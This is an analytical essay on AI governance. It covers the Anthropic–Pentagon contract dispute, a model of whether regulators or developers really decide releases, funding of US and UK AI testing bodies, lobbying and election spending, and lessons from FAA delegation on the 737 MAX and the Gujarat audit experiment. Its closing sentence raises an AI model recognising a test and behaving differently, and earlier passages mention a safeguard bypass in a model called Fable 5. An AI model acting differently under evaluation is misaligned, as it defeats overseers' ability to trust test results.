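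The objection to surveillance is more political. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law might protect very little. For example, federal agencies have bought data on Americans' movements without a warrant. An AI system could quickly turn millions of such records into individual profiles, which would take a person a long time. Anthropic may well be right, but its engineers have no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. Congress has that authority but hasn't settled the question.

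Both arguments are sound but limited. Even Lin said the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, so a developer can limit the government's use of its model only while the government wants the model enough to accept the limits. But the government goes too far when it cuts a developer off from unrelated customers as punishment for refusing to lift those limits.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's rivals accepted weaker limits. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban, and said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the clauses OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes" and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen that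 restriction without asking OpenAI.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". A few days later, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The public argument over Anthropic's refusal may have contributed to that change, which would mean Anthropic influenced a contract it had lost.

Anthropic's losses are hard to estimate. It lost its Pentagon business, and more than 100 corporate customers asked about the risks of dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's injunction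 prevented much of that loss, and no court has calculated how much Anthropic actually lost.

Investors seemed untroubled. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November, after the record share sale. The $200 million agreement was about 0.25% of what that sale raised. A smaller developer that depended mainly on government contracts might not have survived the same treatment, so it would probably have accepted the clause.

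There is little evidence that the military changed its conduct. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he was right, Anthropic had nothing to stop, and the dispute was about future uses and who would decide on them. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether he was right, and even Anthropic couldn't check while its terms were in force.

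The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. It held talks with the company about Mythos only weeks after the designation, and the NSA, which reportedly used the model, is part of the Department of Defense. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a rival's model for ordinary work, but Mythos was harder to replace. A company has the most influence over the government's terms when no competitor can match its product, and that advantage rarely lasts long.

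Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. After its employees protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other companies, including Palantir, and Maven became one of its main AI systems for finding targets. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The military found another supplier for both Google's work and Anthropic's, but the government blacklisted only Anthropic, whose refusal was narrower than Google's.

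### A final ruling or a new law

A final court ruling would decide how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses. If Anthropic won in every court, developers could argue over terms in public with less fear of losing all their federal business. But the Pentagon could still decline to buy from Anthropic and would still put the "any lawful use" clause in its contracts. If Anthropic lost, the 2018 law could apply to any developer whose model might refuse a task, including every large American developer. Developers would then have good reason to keep quiet about their objections. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process".

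Neither outcome would decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. A statute could decide this by limiting the uses themselves. It would apply to whichever model the Pentagon used, including an open model with no supplier to object, and elected politicians would set the limits. A developer could then accept "all lawful uses" with fewer misgivings, since the law would already prohibit the worst uses.

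Such a law would have to be more precise than Anthropic's contract. Banning only surveillance that is already illegal would change nothing, so Congress would have to specify what an agency may do with data it has legally bought. For weapons, Congress would have to specify which decisions a person must make, and how much time and information that person needs. If an officer approves a hundred targets an hour on a model's advice, the officer has formal authority over each strike, but the model's advice may largely determine which targets are struck.

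## Does legal authority give a government real control?

A minister who approves an AI model based on the developer's own tests is in much the same position as an officer who approves strikes on a model's advice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyzes how often someone in this position really makes the decision. The paper is about bosses and subordinates, but its analysis applies fairly well to regulators and developers.

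### A model of who really decides

The regulator has the legal right to choose among several options, such as releasing a model now, adding safeguards first or restricting it to selected customers. The options look alike to anyone who hasn't investigated them, and at least one would turn out very badly. Each side investigates separately and learns either what every option would lead to or nothing. The regulator succeeds with probability *E* and the developer with probability *e*. Both can improve their chances by working harder, though each further gain takes more effort than the last.

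An informed regulator chooses the option it likes best, whatever the developer wants. If only the developer is informed, it proposes its own favourite, and the regulator accepts because a guess could be disastrous. The developer therefore has real control with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* and *e* are the probabilities that the regulator and the developer, respectively, are informed. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

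| | *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator really decides | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Developer really decides | 72% | 36% | 28% |
| Nobody knows enough, so nothing goes ahead | 8% | 4% | 12% |

The regulator has the same legal power in every column. It decides one case in five in the first column and three in five in the second, and the only reason for the difference is that it knows more in the second. The bottom row is too favorable a picture of the United States, where a developer that doesn't understand its model can release it anyway.

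The third column shows a possible drawback of close oversight. A developer benefits from investigating only when the regulator doesn't overrule it, so it works up to the point where (1 − *E*)*b* equals the cost of a little more effort, where *b* is what the developer gains by getting its way. When *E* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for extra effort falls by half, from 0.8*b* to 0.4*b*. If *e* then drops to 0.7 (an invented figure), nobody understands the model in 12% of cases, more than under the weaker regulator.

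Close oversight probably discourages useful work less in frontier AI than in Aghion and Tirole's model, because a developer also studies its AI systems in order to sell them and avoid lawsuits. The effect disappears where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with tax inspections, where closer checks make people behave better. Officials can therefore check closely whether a company guards its model weights or reports incidents. They have more reason to be restrained in second-guessing new safety research.

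A developer may also withhold what it knows. In the model, a subordinate volunteers information only if it would gain more, on average, from letting an informed boss decide than from keeping its own chance to decide. A developer with *e* = 0.9 would volunteer information only if it expected the regulator's preferred option to give it over 90% of what its own preferred option would. Few companies trust a regulator that much, which is a good argument for compulsory disclosure.

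### When the two sides want different things

In this model, uninformed regulators accept developers' proposals because the two sides' interests partly overlap. The developer's favourite option is rarely the regulator's, but it is still better for the regulator than doing nothing. That is plausible for most software, because a company and a government both want a product that works and doesn't cause a scandal.

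An uninformed regulator is less likely to defer to a company if a bad release could be catastrophic. Suppose 95% of releases bring the public a benefit of 1 and the other 5% bring a loss of 30. The average result is 0.95 − 1.5, or −0.55, so a regulator who can't tell the cases apart should refuse. Aghion and Tirole mention a similar exception in a footnote. If one option would harm the boss and the subordinate can produce verifiable evidence, the boss can refuse everything until the subordinate rules that option out.

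A regulator can gain influence without learning much itself by making the developer prove that a model is safe enough. But it still needs to be able to recognise a bad proof. For some dangers, such as secret loyalties, nobody can yet supply a good proof, so a rule that strictly required one would block every frontier model.

### What government testers can find out

A testing body's staff and budget limit *E*, which nobody can measure directly. CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $10 million from Congress and a share of a $10 million loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants more funding for CAISI, estimates that an experienced technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in full. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

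IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The $84 million includes work on international standards and ties with industry, but about $38 million of it is for developing and running tests, not counting computing, contracts and support staff. CAISI is therefore badly short of money even if officials care only about releases. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Mythos appeared.

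At a House hearing in July, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources and said the experts it needs could easily earn more elsewhere. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year, though he told the hearing that CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

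CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head.

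CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, is much better funded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times, but counts only the $10 million from Congress as CAISI's funding. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
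| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | Over 125 in 2025, only some of them working on model safety |
| Pay for technical staff | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale; more in special posts | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 job advertisements | EU civil-service scales |
| Access before release | By voluntary agreement | By voluntary agreement | Mainly documents; its power to test applies to models on the EU market |
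| If a company says no | No penalty | No penalty | Fines and possible limits on sales |

Top pay is similar in the US and Britain, so pay alone doesn't explain why AISI has so many more people. Its larger budget must help, and a steadier political position probably does too.

Voluntary agreements can still give a government good access to models. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, partly in classified settings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. But a company can refuse the next request, and the number of evaluations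 doesn't show how many important releases CAISI missed.

Testing AI agents is getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight. An agent can reach the right result after making a serious mistake, so testers have to read every step. Unless it automates some of this reading, a testing body with a fixed budget will know less about each new model.

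### Whether the person deciding knows it too

The relevant *E* is that of the decision-maker, who may know much less than the government's own experts. The government suspended Fable 5 in June, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier. But Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. It also notes that no official or company is legally required to listen to CAISI.

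In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders can no longer compare what the testers found with what officials did. Officials have since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could tone down the findings to please the industry. Others hope the centre will gain prominence and money. Both could happen, because reporting directly to the White House gives decision-makers more information only if the testers can report unfavourable findings.

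In Europe too, technical knowledge and legal power belong to different bodies. The UK's AISI may understand frontier models better than any other public body, but it has no regulatory powers. It relies on persuasion and connections, such as its chief technology officer's second role advising the prime minister on AI. The EU AI Office can punish a company that refuses to cooperate, but it might not test a model until customers are already using it.

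### When testing has changed a model

Government tests have led developers to fix weaknesses in their systems. Transformer reports that the developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. But OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that weaknesses found by AISI and CAISI had led it to restructure some of its safeguards.

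These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to invent flaws in their own products. But OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the flaws fixed as much as the testers did, so the discoveries don't show who would get their way if the two sides disagreed.

There is no well-documented public case in which a government's own tests led it to stop a launch the developer wanted. The suspension of Fable 5 comes closest, but it started with a warning from Amazon. If officials got their most important evidence from a company that competes with Anthropic, their *E* depended partly on which companies chose to call them.

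### Whether the industry has captured its regulators

Even a well-informed regulator can decide badly if it has come to want what the industry wants. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

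One study included 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in ten, and control of the information that policymakers receive in nine. Deference to the industry's high status and influence over the media came up in seven each. Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none, and fewer worried about strict rules that would shut out competitors. Most also thought that the industry had not yet captured American AI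 policy.

The ranking reasonably reflects what informed outsiders noticed in early 2024, but it can't show which channel changed the most policy. It counts mentions, and lobbying is easier to see than a private phone call. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

Later research tested more directly whether companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract every source cited and checking samples by hand. Business comments cited fewer sources than other comments of the same length, the opposite of what this kind of capture would predict. Universities,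 civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments *alone* let the industry control what regulators know. A developer that has tested its own model doesn't need to cite anyone else's paper, and it can also describe the results at a private meeting. Other studies they review find that businesses have more influence than other commenters on final rules, so businesses can be influential even if they cite few papers.

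Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The abstract posted by the Social Science Research Council reports 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were influence over public debate and evasion of the law, including disputed readings of copyright and privacy rules. By Wei and colleagues' definition, many of these might be attempts at capture or lawbreaking rather than successful capture, because a company that breaks a privacy law hasn't necessarily changed what the regulator wants.

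### What the election money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposing sides on AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state ones. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter regulation. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded Public First, and that Meta set up a third group to oppose state regulation.

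The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its article.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
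| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates had safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis The Intercept published five days before the election, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries.

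Results in the contested races were mixed. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. But in November, voters elected two candidates backed by Public First to Congress, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the drafting of California's and Colorado's AI laws. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

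Donors seem to have influenced voters less than they hoped. Their money may have more effect in Congress, where blocking a bill is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic majority would need four Republicans. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose after opponents spent $8 million might stay quiet even without receiving a donation.

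None of this proves regulatory capture. The industry was divided, since Anthropic, which the proposed rules would bind, paid for much of the campaign in favour of rules. If Congress passes nothing, Trump's opposition would explain that result, though people who feared capture through weak regulation may claim that it proves them right.

### Acting without expertise

Governments don't always need to understand a technology to control it. Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that states still have formidable power over markets, infrastructure and companies, while developers increasingly control the technical decisions and the expertise. The June order against Fable 5 shows that state power. The model went offline the same day the Commerce Department sent a letter, and the department didn't first have to win an argument about how serious the bypass was.

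The claim that authority follows information has a limit, because anyone who can stop a model has some control over it. Often the threat of stopping it is enough. Officials can also use that threat to obtain evidence, as a footnote in Aghion and Tirole suggests.

Legal authority without technical knowledge is much more useful for stopping AI development than for improving it. An official can ban a model without knowing how it works, but needs that knowledge to tell its developer which safeguard to build. The government needed Anthropic's engineers to tighten Fable 5's safeguards, and it needed some way to judge whether the new ones were good enough. Officials also can't ban a dangerous internal project they have never heard of.

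A ban also cuts off ordinary users along with any attackers, and a government that relies on a model for its own defence hurts itself by banning it. Developers may come to expect bans on important models to be short. Export controls on chips are easier to use because officials can restrict a chip by its measured performance without judging any particular model. These controls give a government influence over how much computing a foreign developer can buy, but very little over how the developer uses it.

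A government with formal authority and no expertise can block a release, but only rarely and with serious downsides. Most release decisions require approving a model on the condition that the company makes specific changes, and a government needs its own information to do that.

### Evidence that would settle it

The best evidence would be a series of cases in which a regulator overruled a well-informed developer and it later became clear which of them had been right. Both sides would have to write down their predictions beforehand. In June, for instance, officials and Anthropic could each have recorded how much they expected the bypass to help an attacker.

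One or two disputes wouldn't be enough to tell a regulator's skill from luck. A regulator that guessed by tossing a coin would be right in at least eight of ten disputes about 5% of the time. With only a few serious disputes a year, it could take several years to see enough of them.

It is hard to tell whether a regulator was right to block a release, because a model that nobody can use can't cause the accident the regulator feared. Researchers could get some evidence by studying similar models released later, perhaps from another country or with open weights. The block was probably justified if attackers used those models as officials had predicted, and probably unjustified if the models were available for a year without incident, although defenders might have used that year to repair their systems.

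Approvals need the same scrutiny, because a regulator that blocks only the obvious cases will look accurate while it misses others. That scrutiny would require someone to publish what the testers found before each decision, but CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June.

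## Can safety checks be left to private parties? Evidence from aviation and audits

A regulator that can't hire enough experts can delegate some of its checking to private parties, including the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for more than 50 years. The FAA must certify a new American airliner before anyone can sell it in the United States, but in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

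### How the FAA delegates certification

At first the FAA delegated mainly to individuals. It appointed private engineers, often on a manufacturer's payroll, to examine and test designs on its behalf. A contact at the agency supervised each engineer's work. One former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that they knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets an authorized company appoint employees to act for the agency. Boeing's authorization took effect in August 2009, and AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* reports that the FAA set up a special office to monitor it. The appointed employees now dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer. This saved the FAA time but gave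 it fewer chances to hear about an engineer's doubts.

Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 staff, depending on who counted, and only about 24 were engineers. That is more than 60 delegates for each engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general had already warned of the problem in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), which found that the violations FAA inspectors recorded were often paperwork errors with little bearing on safety.

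The FAA intended to delegate reviews only for well-understood or low-risk designs and to review anything new or critical itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

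In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. The company's own record shows that they decided to use the name MCAS internally but describe it externally as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing delegate approved the decision, but Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name.

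Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more power over the plane. Three FAA offices needed to know, and only one did.

| FAA office | Its job | What it knew about the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decides how much training pilots need | Nothing until after the first crash; it let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual while the redesign was under way |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversees Boeing's delegates | Nothing until after the first crash, because Boeing didn't update its certification plans |
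| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Takes part in test flights | Its staff knew, but didn't tell the other offices |

Boeing's delegates knew more than any of these offices. When MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a company test pilot took over 10 seconds to react and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed a reaction time of about four seconds. Several delegates knew about the test but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016 another delegate asked whether MCAS might activate repeatedly. Boeing concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The FAA never heard about the concern.

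The FAA at first reserved the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing. The agency still issued the final certificate in March 2017, so it kept formal authority while Boeing had most of the knowledge.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. The same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157 and bringing the total to 346. Regulators then grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, for 20 months in the United States (Shepardson, 2021, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*).

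The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames the crashes partly on regulatory capture. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, but other investigators agree on much of the substance. An international panel of aviation regulators also found that the FAA had delegated heavily and lacked the staff to oversee the work. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and that limits in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This weakens the case for delegation more than proof of rule-breaking would have, because it shows that delegates could follow the rules and still leave the regulator ignorant of the plane's most dangerous feature.

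Delegation was one cause, but the FAA also failed to share what its own staff knew, and its managers sometimes overruled its experts. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed a steel enclosure for the lithium batteries on another Boeing plane, the 787. Managers left the choice to Boeing's delegates, who decided against it. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the plane and required a steel enclosure.

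### What the government took back and what it returned

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes. These certificates confirm that each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The agency did the same for the 787 in 2022.

Congress dealt with the design process in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency a say over who becomes a delegate. It also penalizes managers who interfere with delegates, and bars the FAA from delegating checks of some critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

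The rule on interference addressed a real problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived possible "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In August 2020 the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over pressure on delegates at Boeing's South Carolina plant (Werfelman, 2020, *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*).

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the panel had left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA responded by capping production at 38 MAX planes a month. The agency was already issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate itself when Boeing delivered the plane in October 2023, but a government inspector at the end of the production line is unlikely to notice missing bolts behind a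 finished cabin wall.

Direct testing by the state has weaknesses too. While deciding whether the MAX could fly again, the FAA ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, and the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests. A regulator that runs its own tests gains little independence if the company can affect how they are run.

The FAA has since returned some of these powers. In late September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 on alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production cap to 42 a month. A year earlier, the agency still had no set criteria for returning delegated authority to Boeing. Without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether Boeing earned these powers back or the FAA found them too burdensome to keep.

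### What made flying safe

The best evidence for delegation is aviation's accident record. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Manufacturers did most of the certification work throughout that period. Delegation probably helped, since the engineers who design a system usually understand it best, and the FAA could never have hired enough people to replace them.

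The record is limited as evidence because it counts only deaths on American airlines, which leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in planes the FAA had certified. Aviation also has safety arrangements that don't depend on delegation, and these may explain part of the record.

One safeguard in aviation is independent crash investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can't make rules or punish anyone, but it can criticize the regulator as well as the manufacturer. After a battery fire on a 787, the board found that Boeing hadn't considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had failed to notice the omission.

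Aviation also relies on confidential incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to the airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks before and narrowly avoided a crash, but United's warning to its own pilots hadn't reached TWA. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lesson. The FAA generally doesn't penalize an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People are more willing to tell NASA about their mistakes because it has no power to punish airlines.

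Both arrangements would work just as well if government engineers certified every plane, so their success is not an argument for delegation. But a delegated system badly needs them, because they reveal errors that the delegates missed or kept quiet about.

Safety checks also work only if someone acts on the results. The FAA issued a warning to pilots in November 2018, soon after the Lion Air crash. In December it estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019.

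### The experiment in Gujarat

Boeing's delegates worked for the company they were checking. An outside auditor may rely on the company it audits to hire it again, even though it looks more independent. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this dependence matters.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But factories that reported what they paid spent about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

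Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. They studied 473 factories for two years and randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
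- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system. At those factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The auditors' results were especially bad for airborne particles. They put 7% of factories above the limit, while the engineers put 59% above it.

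Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system than in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the highest readings.

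Honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to punish it, and did little elsewhere. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. When a reading was more than ten times the legal limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off power, compared with under 10% for readings just above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

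The factories received all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they had some effect of their own. The experiment also can't show whether the improvement would last beyond two years. The engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

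### What a false pass is worth to an auditor

A hypothetical example shows why the old system produced false reports. Suppose an AI auditor will lose $10 million in future fees from a client if it reports that the client's safeguards are inadequate. If it passes the client anyway, it has a 5% chance of being caught and penalized $50 million. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, so an auditor that cares only about money gains $7.5 million on average by lying.

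| Arrangement | Cost of an honest fail | Expected penalty for a false pass | Better for the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company chooses the auditor; 5% chance of discovery | $10 million | $2.5 million | False pass |
| The company chooses the auditor; 30% chance of discovery | $10 million | $15 million | Honest fail |
| A public body assigns the auditor; 5% chance of discovery | $0 | $2.5 million | Honest fail |

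If the company still chooses its auditor, the chance of discovery has to exceed 20%, or the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Large penalties are of limited use, because an audit firm with $20 million in assets can't pay $50 million. Taking the choice away from the company works better here, since the auditor no longer loses the client by being honest. But the company might offer a bribe, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee might skip the work, so audits also need to be rechecked.

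The same reasoning applies to penalties on the companies themselves. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of FAA cases, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits were more than $80 billion over the five years when most of the violations occurred.

### What this means for AI audits

In California and Illinois, the developer will choose its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Reputation may keep some AI auditors honest, especially those that publish their findings, but Gujarat's old system shows that licences and a threat of removal on paper may not be enough. A state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a pool of fees charged to developers. It would have to allow for the small number of qualified auditors and their conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where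 an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of frontier AI would.

A government testing body could then repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests. If it repeated 20% of them, an auditor who faked one result would have a 20% chance of having it rechecked, and one who faked five would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one rechecked. This would need far fewer public experts than repeating every test, though they would have to be skilled enough to recognize a faked result.

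The 737 MAX case suggests further rules. Auditors and a developer's safety staff should be able to report a serious concern directly to officials, even if the developer hasn't broken a specific requirement. A developer that substantially changes a model after an audit should have to tell everyone who relied on the result, since approval of the old version may no longer mean much. An incident-reporting body without power to punish could also collect reports of smaller mistakes that staff would hesitate to report to a regulator, and warn rival developers about them.

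The comparison with aviation and pollution fails in several ways. Engineers have long experience of how aircraft fail, and regulators have settled standards for much of what they check. Regulators certified the first 737 in 1967, and later versions kept much of its design. AI developers release new models every few months, and there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give with a cyberattack.

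An AI model's abilities are also much harder to measure than factory smoke. Two engineers who test the same smoke sample should get similar readings, but two competent AI testers can get different results because one found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Paying auditors to match a government recheck could therefore reward them for copying the government's methods, including its mistakes. The factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An AI model may similarly recognize a test and behave differently, and an unannounced visit won't solve that problem.

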